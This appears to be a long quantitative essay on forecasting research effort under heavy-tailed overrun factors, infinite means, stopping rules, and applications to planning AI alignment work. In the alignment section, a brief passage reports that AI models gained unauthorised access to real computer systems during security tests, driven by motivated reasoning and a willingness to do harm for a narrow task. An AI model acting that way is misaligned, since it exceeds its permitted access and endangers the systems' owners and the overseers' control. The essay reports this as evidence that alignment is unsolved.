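Under B, nearly a third of the specialist's probability lies in the part of the curve that overruns dominate, and under C, half does. The planner's crossover under B is at 5.4 billion researcher-years, more than any field will use. The specialist's and planner's crossovers are so far apart because sigma is squared in the exponent. A forecaster with a sigma of 2, which most people would consider midway between the two, would have a crossover under B at 181 times the median.

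This changes one conclusion from the log-uniform case. Under B, that prior gives a field that has failed after 1,000,000 researcher-years a 59% chance of succeeding if it doubles its effort. The lognormal prior has no upper bound where a Pareto tail could begin, and it gives a chance of 33% with the factor and 37% without it. The chance would approach 59% only after billions of researcher-years. The two priors agree better on the chance that the problem needs more than 1,000,000 researcher-years. Before the correction, the log-uniform prior gave 0% and the lognormal gave 4%, and under B they give 6.7% and 7.2%. So a planner who wants to know how likely the problem is to be very hard can use either prior once she has corrected it, but her prediction after a long failure depends on which one she picked.

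For the specialist, the power law already applies at 1,000,000, and his chance of success per doubling of effort is 59%. If he keeps failing, he concludes that his forecast was wrong by an ever larger factor, while the planner concludes for a very long time that the forecast should have been higher.

Cui and Wang prove a version of Breiman's lemma that allows some dependence between the overrun factor and the estimate. In their version, the chance of a large overrun given the estimate G is s(G) times its usual value, where s is a positive function. The constant becomes E[s(G) × G^α] and the exponent stays the same. If very large overruns are three times as likely when the estimate is above the median as when it is below, then under B the specialist's far tail holds about 40% more probability than under independence, and the planner's about 50% more. The exponent also stays the same when actual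 effort grows as a power of the estimate, as in relations found in software records. If D is proportional to K × G^1.1, then G^1.1 is another lognormal, with a sigma 1.1 times as large.

The lemma has a converse. Hazra and Maulik (2010), in *Tail Behavior of Randomly Weighted Sums*, report that if a product has a power-law tail and one factor is light enough, then under some technical conditions the other factor must have a power-law tail with the same exponent. Cotton-Barratt hoped that a broad collection of solved problems would reveal the tail exponent of difficulty. If such a collection showed a power law and people's estimates for those problems were roughly lognormal, the exponent would come from the overruns. But the crossover makes this hard to use in practice. Under B, with estimates as spread out as the planner's, a collection would need tens of thousands of problems to include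 even a few beyond the crossover, and its tail would look lognormal until then.

### When the prior has a power-law tail too

These calculations don't apply to Fallenstein and Mennen's Pareto prior if its tail is as heavy as the factor's, because E[G^α] is then infinite. *On closure and factorization properties of subexponential and related distributions* covers the general case of unequal tails, where the product has the same exponent as the heavier tail, provided the lighter tail is negligible in comparison.

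For two independent Pareto variables that start at 1, the density formulas of Adamska and colleagues can be integrated to give the exact chance of exceeding x. With exponents α for the factor and β for the prior, it is

P(D > x) = (αx^(−β) − βx^(−α)) / (α − β),

where x is a multiple of the prior's minimum. Take a prior with β = 1, as in Gott's rule, which gives a 1% chance of exceeding 100 times the minimum. B has a lighter tail than this prior, so the prior's exponent survives and the roles in Breiman's lemma are reversed. The factor sets only the constant, E[K^β], which for β = 1 is the mean of K, or 4.3. At 100 times the minimum the increase has reached 3.5 times, for a chance of 3.5%.

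C has a slightly heavier tail than the prior, so its exponent of 0.92 determines the limiting tail. The chance at 100 times the minimum becomes 6.6%, whereas the lemma's limiting formula would have given 18%. Power laws with exponents of 1 and 0.92 diverge so slowly that the formula becomes accurate to within a tenth only at about a trillion times the minimum, so the rule that the heavier tail dominates, though correct here, is of almost no use for planning.

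If the exponents are equal, the formula above breaks down and a logarithm appears:

P(D > x) = x^(−α) × (1 + α ln x).

Dyszewski and Mikosch (2020), in *Homogeneous Mappings of Regularly Varying Vectors*, call it well known that the product then keeps the common exponent. The logarithm still matters at sizes that a planner might care about. With α = 1.3 for both, it raises the chance of exceeding 100 times the minimum sevenfold, from 0.25% to 1.8%, and the chance of exceeding 10,000 times the minimum thirteenfold. The chance rises because many combinations give the same product. A required effort of 100 times the minimum can come from an estimate of 100 with no overrun, from 10 with an overrun of 10, or from 1 with an overrun of 100, and no single combination accounts for most of the probability.

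### A factor heavier than any power law

The Student t-distribution that Bernhardsson fitted to ln K for software tasks gives K a heavier tail than B and C do. The chance that K exceeds x falls roughly as (ln x)^(−ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. That is slower than x^(−α) for any positive α.

A t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.76 roughly reproduces the fit that Bernhardsson reports. The 99th percentile of K is 32 in both, and the 99.99th is 23 million, compared with his 55 million. The table compares this t-distribution with the Pareto stand-ins.

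| Chance that K exceeds | B: Pareto, 1.3 | C: Pareto, 0.92 | Log-scale t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 69 | 1 in 220 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 158,000 | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 63 million | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 5,400 |

At a ratio of 100, the t factor is milder than C. Beyond that, its chance of exceeding a threshold falls so slowly that squaring the threshold, from 10,000 to 100 million, divides the chance by only about 8.

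As a multiplier, it is an extreme case of Breiman's lemma. Cui and Wang's statement of the theorem allows an exponent of zero, the exponent for a tail this heavy. The constant is then E[G^0] = 1 for every prior. For large enough x, the chance that D exceeds x is therefore nearly the same as the chance that K does, whatever the forecast's median or spread.

For the specialist this happens fairly early. His chance of needing more than 100 times his median is about 0.6%, about the same as under B, but his chance of needing more than 10,000 times his median is about 1 in 1,500, compared with 1 in 68,000 under B. The planner's prior already gave a 1 in 360 chance of needing more than 10,000 times her median. That is several times the chance that the t factor alone exceeds 10,000, so her prior still supplies most of that risk.

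The project records can't show whether the specialist should worry about this, because the largest IT cost ratio was only 280. Bernhardsson went back to a plain lognormal for the overrun ratio in a later post, *σ-driven project management* (2022). Between ratios of 100 and 300 there are at least a few projects to check against, and in that range the choice among the t and Pareto factors matters less than the choice between B and C. The specialist can use any of these factors to conclude that 2 in a million was far too low, but not to determine whether an overrun ratio of 10,000 is a one-in-a-thousand event or one in a hundred thousand.

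## Infinite expected cost: what a tail exponent of one or less means

Changing the probability of an overrun factor of 10,000 from one in a hundred thousand to one in a thousand has almost no effect on the planner's chance of success, but it greatly increases the average effort she should expect, because each outcome adds its size multiplied by its probability to the average. Under C, the Pareto factor with a tail exponent of 0.92, the average effort is infinite, even though C lowers her chance of success by 1,000 researcher-years only from 40% to 31%.

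### Three regimes for the tail exponent

A Pareto factor that starts at 1 has probability x^(−α) of exceeding x, and its mean is 1 plus the area under the curve x^(−α) from 1 upwards. We can split this area into tenfold stretches, from 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on. Each stretch is ten times as long as the one before, but the probabilities in it are smaller by a factor of 10^α, so its area is 10^(1−α) times the previous area.

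With an exponent of 1.3, each stretch adds half as much as the one before, and the total converges to 4.3. With an exponent of 1, every stretch adds 2.3, and the total grows without limit. With an exponent of 0.92, each stretch adds 20% more than the one before. The variance is finite only if the exponent is above 2, because it depends on the average of K², to which each stretch adds 10^(2−α) times as much as the one before.

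| Tail exponent | Mean | Variance | Example from the IT records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | infinite | infinite | cost, 2025 study (0.92) |
| above 1, up to 2 | finite | infinite | cost, 2022 study (1.3) |
| above 2 | finite | finite | duration, 2022 study (2.3) |

The top two rows are easy to confuse. In a footnote, Flyvbjerg and colleagues write as if a distribution with infinite variance had no well-defined mean, but their own exponent of 1.3 gives an infinite variance and a finite mean.

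Infinite means can arise from simple distributions. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) gives the example of 1/U, where U is drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, which is a Pareto variable with an exponent of exactly 1. If a team's speed is equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum, the time it needs for a fixed piece of work also has a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, so its mean is infinite. The paper also collects exponents below 1 that researchers have estimated from real losses, including about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta and 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents.

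### Expected effort in the running example

If K is independent of the estimate, a problem estimated at g researcher-years has an expected requirement of g times the mean of K. Averaging over all the estimates gives

E[D] = E[G] × E[K].

The planner's mean estimate is 86,900, so the four stand-ins give the following results.

| Factor applied | Mean of K | Expected effort | Success by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
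| None | 1 | 86,900 | 40% |
| A: lognormal | 3.3 | 286,000 | 34% |
| B: Pareto, 1.3 | 4.3 | 376,000 | 33% |
| C: Pareto, 0.92 | infinite | infinite | 31% |
| D: IT-like | 1.8 | 157,000 | 39% |

D nearly doubles the expected effort but lowers the planner's chance of success by little more than one percentage point. Under B, outcomes above her original upper bound of 1,000,000 have a probability of 6.7% and account for 77% of the mean. How that 6.7% is spread above the bound cannot affect her chance of success with a budget of 1,000, because the budget runs out first.

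No prior can make the mean of D finite under C. The planner's smallest estimate is 10, so D is always at least 10 times K. Since K has an infinite mean, D must have one too. This holds even if K depends on the estimate. It also holds for the specialist, whose range is much narrower, and for someone who knows the estimate exactly.

### How the average of a growing sample behaves

As a sample grows, its average approaches the mean, provided the mean is finite. Chen and Wang note that when a positive quantity has an infinite mean, the average grows without limit. The difference comes from the largest project in the sample. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, the largest overrun factor in a sample of n IT projects should grow roughly as n^0.77, where 0.77 is 1 divided by their tail exponent. A sample ten times as large would then have a maximum about 6 times as large. The average divides that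 maximum by ten times as many projects, so the worst project has less effect on the average as the sample grows.

With C's exponent, the maximum grows as n^1.09, so a sample with ten times as many projects has a maximum about 12 times as large. So the worst project adds more to the average in the larger sample than in the smaller one.

Under C, the sample average grows so slowly that someone watching it might not notice. Its median is about 8 for 100 projects, 13 for 1,000 and 33 for a million. The average drifts down for long stretches, as if it were converging, and then jumps when an extreme project arrives. B's average does converge, but a tenfold larger sample reduces the typical error by a factor of only 1.7, compared with 3.2 for a quantity with finite variance. Over any realistic number of projects, the two averages look much the same.

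The same effect makes it harder to share the risk. Suppose two funders each have a project with the same estimate and agree to split both bills equally. With a finite mean, splitting makes each funder less likely to face a very large bill, by about 19% under B. Chen and Wang describe a recent proof that for independent Pareto losses with an exponent of 1 or less, the split bill is at least as likely as the undivided one to exceed any given amount. Under C, splitting raises the chance of a very large bill by about 6%. So a funder who supports many such problems can't rely on the low bills to offset the high ones.

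### Finite resources and the choice of a ceiling

One objection to an infinite mean is that the effort people can spend is limited. Ten million people working for a century would supply a billion researcher-years, and a field that needed more would have to stop. Any quantity with an upper limit has a finite mean, so C can't literally describe the effort that anyone will spend.

If K can't exceed a ceiling c, and every larger value counts as c, the mean of a Pareto factor that starts at 1 is

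1 + (c^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α).

For C, the mean is about 10 with a ceiling of 1,000 and about 26 with a ceiling of a million. For B, it is 3.9 and 4.3. The ceiling makes the mean finite in both cases, but under C the mean depends heavily on where the ceiling is.

Limiting the total effort makes more sense than limiting the overrun factor. The next table gives the average effort that a field would spend if it worked until it solved the planner's problem or used up all the effort available.

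| Total available (researcher-years) | Average spent under B | Average spent under C |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 265,000 | 420,000 |
| 100 million | 320,000 | 707,000 |
| 1 billion | 348,000 | 1,050,000 |
| 10 billion | 362,000 | 1,470,000 |
| Unlimited | 376,000 | infinite |

Someone who believes B can be vague about the ceiling, because raising it from 10 million to 10 billion increases the average by little more than a third. Under C, the same change multiplies the average by 3.5. The ceiling makes C's average finite, but the result depends heavily on a judgement about how much effort the world could ever put in, which can't be made from project records. Chen and Wang warn that imposing bounds on infinite-mean models can give varying or misleading results.

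Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, propose a way to build the ceiling into the statistics. They consider a quantity with a heavy tail and a very remote upper limit H, where all the observations lie far below H. An analyst who ignores H may fit an exponent below 1 and conclude that the mean is infinite, although the limit guarantees that it isn't. Their method stretches the data with the function

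φ(y) = L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L)),

where L is the lower limit. This leaves ordinary values almost unchanged and sends H to infinity. The analyst fits a power law to the stretched data, where an exponent below 1 causes no contradiction, and then reverses the function to calculate the mean of the original quantity. Taleb and Cirillo call the result the shadow mean, because it isn't immediately visible in the data.

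Taleb and Cirillo compare the shadow mean with the means from two simpler methods. One discards all outcomes above the ceiling and scales up the probabilities of the rest. The other counts those outcomes as equal to the ceiling, as in the formula for c above. For C with a ceiling of 1,000, discarding them gives a mean of 8.5, the shadow mean is 9.3, and counting them at the ceiling gives 10.2. (They say that discarding should give a higher mean than their own method, but with C's exponent it gives a lower one.) With a ceiling of a million, the three means are 23, 25 and 26, so the choice of method matters much less than the choice of ceiling.

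Their method is most persuasive when the quantity has a known upper limit. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applies it to war deaths, which can't exceed the world's population. The standard deviation estimated from the fitted tail is about three times the sample's, because the sample contains too few of the worst wars. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) uses the same approach for pandemics and warns that people can wrongly infer an infinite mean from the data. Research effort has limits too, but they are harder to determine than the size of a population.

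A ceiling on K does keep a small change in the tail exponent from making the mean infinite. Without a ceiling, an exponent of 0.95 gives an infinite mean and an exponent of 1.05 gives a mean of 21, although the IT records are far too few to tell these exponents apart. With a ceiling of 1,000, the means are 9.3 and 6.8, a modest difference that better matches how little the evidence separates the two exponents. The jump to infinity at an exponent of 1 comes from overruns beyond the ceiling, where there are no data.

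### Stopping, and comparing problems that all look infinitely costly

The planner can also stop. Her field will spend at most 1,000 researcher-years, so its average effort is about 690 before any correction and 770 under C. A funder who gave many problems like hers up to 1,000 researcher-years each would spend about 1,700 per solved problem without the correction and 2,500 under C. The increase is substantial, but the total is finite even without assuming a limit on the world's resources. Expected effort is infinite only for someone who has promised to finish whatever happens. The Swedish nuclear industry was closer to that position than a research foundation is, because it had to pay for dismantling its power plants.

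Even for someone in that position, an infinite mean is a poor guide to choosing between projects. Projects estimated at 100 and 10,000 researcher-years both have infinite expected effort under C. If new software made every researcher 1,000 times as productive, the planner's chance of success by her deadline would rise from 31% to 91%, but the expected effort would still be infinite.

Economists know this problem from the St Petersburg paradox, in which a lottery pays 2^n dollars with probability 2^(−n) for every whole number n from 1 up. Each possible prize adds one dollar to the expected payoff, so the total is infinite, yet few people would pay more than 20 dollars to play. Daniel Bernoulli answered in 1738 that people value money by its logarithm, which makes the lottery's value finite. But Chen and Wang point out that it is easy to design a lottery with larger prizes whose value is infinite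 even on a logarithmic scale.

They recommend comparing whole distributions instead. One project is better than another if, for every amount x, it has a smaller chance of costing more than x. By this test, the project estimated at 100 beats the one estimated at 10,000, and the productive researchers beat the ordinary ones. Percentiles also work, because any percentile below 100% is finite however heavy the tail is. The average of the worst 5% of outcomes doesn't work, because it is infinite if the mean is.

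The test can't rank two projects when one is better at some amounts and worse at others. For such cases, Chen and Wang adapt the older overtaking criterion, which subtracts one project's effort from the other's at each percentile and adds up the differences. This can rank two projects with infinite mean effort, but it also produces strange rankings. Consider a problem estimated at 1 researcher-year, with C as its overrun factor, and another that will certainly take 100,000. If each researcher-year counts equally, the criterion prefers the second problem, although the first has only a 1 in 40,000 chance of taking that long. With a ceiling of a million on K, the first problem takes 26 researcher-years on average and ranks far ahead. A reasonable planner would also choose the first problem.

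### The dismal theorem and Nordhaus's reply

Economists debated this at length in the case of climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asked how much people today should give up to secure one extra unit of consumption for people two centuries from now. The answer depends on how poor those people might be, because an extra unit is worth more to someone who has little. If future consumption can fall close to zero with enough probability, the answer is infinite. This result is known as the dismal theorem.

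His derivation starts with the logarithm of future consumption, which can follow an ordinary bell curve of unknown width. He gives the width a scale-invariant prior and updates it on a finite number of observations. Averaging over the remaining uncertainty turns the bell curve into a heavy-tailed Student t-distribution, as in Bernhardsson's model of software tasks. The value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially as the logarithm of consumption falls, so its expectation diverges, as the mean overrun did in that model. More data make the tail thinner, but the expectation stays infinite for any finite number of observations.

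The argument also applies to the planner. A has a finite mean only because it assumes sigma is known to be 1. If she had to learn sigma from 106 project records, the number Little had, and started from a scale-invariant prior, her mean for K would be infinite, even if the records looked perfectly lognormal.

With 106 records and a sigma near 1, larger overruns contribute less and less to the mean until the factor reaches about 10^46, after which the contributions grow again. Any ceiling the planner could take seriously therefore removes the infinity and leaves a mean close to A's 3.3. The infinite mean gives her a reason to worry only under C. There, each tenfold range of overruns adds more to the mean than the last, right from the start, so a ceiling has a large effect wherever she puts it.

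Weitzman knew that he needed some limit. He proposed a number like the value of a statistical life, which governments use to weigh spending against small risks of death, but for the end of civilisation. The results of a cost-benefit analysis would then depend mainly on that number, and an analyst would have to follow the tail a very long way before cutting it off. Weitzman complained that nobody can say in general where it is safe to cut off a fat tail, as an analyst can with a thin one.

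Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, answered that the theorem requires a fat tail, harm that grows fast enough and without any upper limit, and an uncertain quantity that itself has no limit. The planner's problem has the same structure. If the harm from a long effort grows as the effort to the power p, the expected harm is infinite when p is at least as large as the tail exponent. So the threshold of 1 applies only if every researcher-year adds the same harm. If harm grew with the square of the effort, expected harm would be infinite under B too. If harm levelled off at some point, expected harm would be finite even under C.

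He then looked for limits in the climate data. An Antarctic ice core records how temperature and carbon dioxide moved together over 400,000 years. Since warming also releases carbon dioxide, the correlation overstates how much warming the gas causes, so it gives an upper bound. Nordhaus put the bound at roughly 12°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman's paper had already anticipated this kind of argument. He wrote that even if physics limits the temperature, economists know so little about the damage at very high temperatures that the loss of welfare is unbounded for practical purposes.

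Nordhaus also estimated how heavy the tail of economic disasters is, using the worst declines in output per person across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His tail exponents ranged from about 2.3 for the most severe declines to 4.5. He concluded that with an exponent of 3, the theorem would hold only for people with a relative risk aversion (how steeply the value of an extra unit of consumption rises as consumption falls) of at least 4, which he thought higher than people normally show. But his condition uses the exponent of the density of consumption near zero, which is 1 less than the tail exponent he estimated, so the threshold appears to be 3. This weakens his empirical case somewhat but doesn't affect his point about the conditions.

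His most useful argument for a planner is that the theorem doesn't involve a choice between policies. If no available policy could stop the worst asteroids, the tail of asteroid damage would have no bearing on what to do, however much it dominated the expected loss. Likewise, if two research strategies face the same risk of an extreme overrun, the planner can ignore that risk when she compares them. He also describes three degrees of influence a tail can have. It may be irrelevant to a decision, it may affect the decision but still let the best choice settle as the analyst includes rarer events, or it may keep the best choice from ever settling. Expected effort belongs to the middle case under B and to the last under C. The planner's chance of success by 1,000 is close to the irrelevant case under both.

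Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas about fat tails than to the particular form he had given them. The idea that holds up best is that the answer can depend mostly on a limit the analyst chooses, as in the table of average spending under C. For effort, though, Nordhaus's argument is stronger, because a field can stop working on a problem and its resources do run out. Neither is true in the same way of climate damage.

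### Heavy tails and impossible problems

The expected effort is also infinite if there is any positive probability that no amount of work will solve the problem, even if every solvable case takes little work. The planner might therefore arrive at an infinite expected effort in two ways. She might believe that the problem is certainly solvable and that C describes the overruns, or that A describes the overruns but the problem has a 10% chance of being impossible. The table shows the chance under each belief that the problem is still unsolved after a given amount of work.

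| Effort spent (researcher-years) | C, certainly solvable | A, 10% chance of impossibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69.3% | 69.4% |
| 1 million | 9.4% | 16.5% |
| 10 million | 1.1% | 10.2% |
| 1 billion | 0.02% | 10.0% |

At her budget, the two beliefs are practically identical, and both give an infinite expected effort. They differ noticeably only after a field has spent much more. Under C, the chance of failure keeps falling towards zero because every solvable problem is eventually solved, whereas with a 10% chance of impossibility it never falls below 10%, however much the field spends.

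The infinite mean hides this difference, so it is better to ask separately how likely a solution is to exist and how much effort it takes on average if one does. With A and a 10% chance of impossibility, the answers are 90% and 286,000 researcher-years. Under C, they are 100% and infinity. A billion researcher-years would leave about 1 problem in 6,000 unsolved under C. For a field that could never exceed that total, those problems would be impossible in practice, but they are hundreds of times rarer than the impossible problems in the first case.

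A and C also differ in what failure implies. If the planner combines A with a 10% chance that the problem is impossible, and the field has spent 10 million researcher-years without success, that probability rises to 98%. With C, it rises to 91%, because a very large overrun is a more credible explanation under C. In either case, such a long failure provides more evidence about whether a solution exists than about the shape of the tail.

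She can't distinguish the two explanations using project records, because they contain only finished projects, which were all possible. A terminated project might have needed ten times more money or might never have worked, and nobody continued it long enough to find out. Bernhardsson's reading of his most extreme predicted tasks as essentially impossible has the same problem. If some of the heavy tail in a fitted curve really represents impossible tasks, the exponent is the wrong way to account for them, because a power law implies that enough work would finish every task.

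## Planning alignment effort with a corrected prior

The planner's foundation now asks her about AI alignment, which the field may have to solve by an unknown date. She can work out the chance of success, the value of a little more effort and when to abandon an approach, but expected effort won't help her much.

### What counts as a researcher-year

Alignment work uses researchers' time, computing power and, increasingly, the time of AI systems. The planner's range has a single unit, so she has to convert them into researcher-years, and some researcher-years should count for more than others. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, weights them by relevance, so work done long before advanced AI exists counts for less because it is harder to tell then which questions will matter.

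She also has to decide what "solved" means. Transformer's April 2026 article *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, doesn't think the field is ready to align systems smarter than people. He is more hopeful about the "much easier" goal of building a model that does alignment research as well as people do and can be trusted to do it. The effort required for the two goals could differ by a large factor, so a range isn't much use unless she specifies which goal it covers.

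The article also estimates that about 100 full-time researchers were thinking seriously about catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018, and about 600 by 2025. Steady growth between those figures would total about 2,000 researcher-years. The count includes people who work on risks other than alignment and leaves out engineers who make commercial models behave well, so it could be off by a factor of 2 either way.

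### How hard the people involved think it is

Optimists and pessimists have both written recently about the difficulty of alignment, though rarely in numbers. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He thinks that if this bought "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels, and companies used the time for alignment, it could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejected the idea that building AI is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He believes the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

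Others doubt this. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but calls even the best practice Anthropic hopes to spread "woefully inadequate". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car, not just slow down. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, a researcher left Anthropic in September because he saw a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. The newspaper adds that Anthropic had just raised its own rating, from "very low" to "low", of the risk that its models go off the rails.

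There is also some direct evidence that alignment, in the sense of reliable behaviour, remains unsolved for current models, let alone smarter ones. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

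The planner can't infer the required effort from these statements, because an estimate of a 10% chance of disaster depends on how soon people need alignment and what happens if they don't have it, as well as on how hard it is. Someone who thinks the problem is easy but the deadline very near could give the same figure as someone who thinks it is very hard and the deadline distant.

Amodei's "year or two" comes closest to an estimate. If it is one, and he hasn't already allowed for overruns, the overrun factor applies to it. Suppose he means that two more years of work would be enough. The chance that the work takes more than four years is then 11% under D, the stand-in that copies the IT records, and 53% under C, the Pareto factor with an infinite mean. Without a better estimate, the planner keeps her range of 10 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, which is wide enough to cover the views of the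 optimists and most of the pessimists.

### What a little more effort is worth

Assume first that alignment is all-or-nothing, so that effort has value only if the total reaches D. If the field will spend 1,000 researcher-years without the planner, an extra 100 matters only if D lies between 1,000 and 1,100. The chance of that is ln(1.1)/11.51, or 0.83%. Under C it is 0.82%, because the correction hardly changes the density in the middle of the range. The correction lowers her chance of success from 40% to 31%, but her grant adds almost exactly as much to it as before. Pessimism about overruns therefore gives her no reason to spend less on alignment and little reason to spend more.

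A planner who replaced her range with a single best guess would badly misjudge her grant's chance of deciding whether alignment succeeds. If she treats her median of 3,160 as the known requirement, expects the field to spend 3,000, and can add 300, her grant seems certain to be decisive. Under her full range, the chance is again 0.83%. Enthusiasts make a version of this mistake when they argue that the world is slightly off track and that one focused push would solve the problem.

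The same guess can also make effort look worthless. If the field will spend 1,000 and she can add 100, the total falls far short of 3,160 and the grant seems to achieve nothing, although it adds the same 0.83 points. This is the more likely error for someone who has just corrected a forecast upwards. Anyone who multiplies 3,160 by 3 and concludes that the effort is hopeless is ignoring the cases where the problem is easier than that.

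The width of the range matters much more here than the overrun factor. For the second planner, whose range runs only from 100 to 10,000, an extra 10% of effort adds 2.1 points before any correction.

The value of extra effort is also stable only because the log-uniform curve is flat. For the specialist, whose prior is lognormal with the same median and a sigma of 1, the lognormal factor A cuts the value of a little more effort by 41% at a budget of 1,000 researcher-years, because it moves his curve away from that budget. At 10,000, A raises the value by 30%. Before the correction, he thought a field with that budget would probably have finished, so extra effort there looked wasteful. Correcting for overruns therefore strengthens the case for funding a problem that a confident forecaster thinks is nearly solved.

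### An extra year or two

Slowing AI development would give alignment researchers more time before the deadline. In the planner's model, tripling total effort adds ln 3/w, or 9.5 percentage points, to her chance of success with or without the correction. Going from 1,000 to 3,000 researcher-years raises that chance from 40% to 49.5% without the correction and from 31% to 40% under C. The tripled effort under C therefore returns her to the 40% she estimated before she allowed for overruns.

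But an extra year probably wouldn't triple the total. If the field starts from 2,000 researcher-years and 600 researchers and grows at its 2018 to 2025 pace, one more year adds about 35% and two years add about 80%. Tripling the total in a single year would take about 3,900 more researcher-years, which would require over six times the 2025 workforce.

The table shows the gain from more time at that pace. The last two columns also use the fact that the first 2,000 researcher-years didn't solve the problem, which raises the chance that the next ones will.

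| Extra time | Total effort grows by a factor of | Points added, judged before any work | Points added after 2,000 have failed, no correction | Same, under C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.35 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| 2 years | 1.80 | 5.1 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| 3.8 years | 3 | 9.5 | 17.6 | 15.0 |

After a failure, the correction makes a small difference because C leaves more probability on the hard cases. With or without the correction, two years reduce the probability of failure by less than ten percentage points. That matters a lot if failure would be catastrophic, but most people wouldn't call it a large reduction in risk.

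Amodei could reply that the count undervalues current work. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to act coherently or deceive anyone, whereas today's models offer almost endless insight into what can go wrong. If a researcher-year spent on today's models counts for five spent on earlier ones, one extra year multiplies the total by 2.75 and is worth about three and a half ordinary years. The relevance weights therefore matter far more than the overrun factor in this calculation, and nobody has measured those weights.

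He might also have a narrower range in mind. For the specialist, going from 1,000 to 3,000 researcher-years raises the chance of success from 12% to 48%, which would justify the word "greatly". But that gain depends on knowing that the required effort is a little above the present level, and A cuts it to about 20 points. So the larger the benefit of a slowdown appears, the more it depends on the work not overrunning its forecast.

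All of these figures assume that the extra time goes to alignment, which is Amodei's condition. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he wants the time for: better operations, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside models) and more testing. Better operations might prevent accidents like the summer's without adding to the total that D measures.

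The only slowdown with a specific length so far is Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving AI capabilities. Amodei presents the wait as an experiment and a small first step. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models remain before the critical point, which makes 84 days of waiting. Even if all 84 days postponed the deadline, they would add about one percentage point after 2,000 researcher-years of failure.

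### Targets that exist even when the mean does not

A funder might instead want to know how much effort would give a given chance of success. That amount is a percentile of the required effort, and it is finite even under C. The table gives these percentiles in researcher-years.

| Chance of success | No correction | A: lognormal | B: Pareto, 1.3 | C: Pareto, 0.92 | D: IT-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
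| 80% | 100,000 | 200,000 | 216,000 | 296,000 | 117,000 |
| 90% | 316,000 | 680,000 | 682,000 | 938,000 | 369,000 |
| 95% | 562,000 | 1.5 million | 1.3 million | 2.0 million | 657,000 |
| 99% | 891,000 | 4.6 million | 4.3 million | 11.5 million | 1.5 million |

For targets up to about 90%, the correction multiplies the effort by roughly the geometric mean of K, which is 3.0 for C. Beyond that, the multiplier grows quickly and reaches 13 for C at 99%, because a 99% target has to cover nearly all the estimates in the range and the large overruns as well.

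The tail of K matters for alignment because people who worry about catastrophe usually want high confidence. A planner can set an 80% target without knowing whether overruns follow a lognormal or a power law, since A and B differ there by less than a tenth. At 99%, A and B still agree by coincidence, but C requires more than twice as much effort as either. A planner who says that alignment must be 99% certain before AI companies go further is therefore taking a position on overruns of a factor of 10 or more.

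She also has to allow for the possibility that alignment is impossible. If the chance of that is 10%, no amount of effort gives a 95% chance of success. An 80% chance is still attainable, but it now takes 278,000 researcher-years without the correction and 825,000 under C. This increase is larger than most of the differences between the stand-ins.

### When to give up

A planner without a deadline should continue as long as the next researcher-year is worth more than it costs. Let V be the value of a solution, measured in the researcher-years of other work that she would give up for it. The next researcher-year succeeds with a probability equal to the hazard, so she continues while the hazard times V is greater than 1. Past the upper bound of her range the hazard is α/z under a Pareto factor, and the rule becomes

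α × V > z.

She continues while alpha times the value of success exceeds the effort already spent. If a solution is worth 10 million researcher-years, she stops at 13 million under B and 9.2 million under C. She stops sooner under C because its tail is heavier, so each failure is stronger evidence that much work remains.

Inside the range, the hazard is lower than α/z, and the correction changes her behaviour more. Suppose she values a solution at 500,000 researcher-years. Under the original prior she never stops before 1,000,000, because the hazard starts to rise again before it is low enough for her to stop. Under C she stops at about 178,000.

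The rule makes little practical difference for alignment as a whole. Anyone who thinks that failure could kill everyone would put V far above any effort the field could supply, so time or resources will run out before the rule would end the work. The field also has no other alignment problem to switch to. The rule matters more for a single research agenda, because a team can abandon it and take up another.

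In 2022, Bernhardsson worked out a rule for when a team should abandon a project. He assumes that actual time follows a lognormal distribution around the estimate, that all projects are worth the same, that a team gets no feedback until a project suddenly finishes, and that other projects nearly as good are waiting. The team gives up when the return on another day's work falls below the return at the start. With a sigma of 1, that happens at 320% of the estimate, and the team finishes 88% of its projects. With a sigma of 1.4, it happens at 72% of the estimate, and the team finishes 41%.

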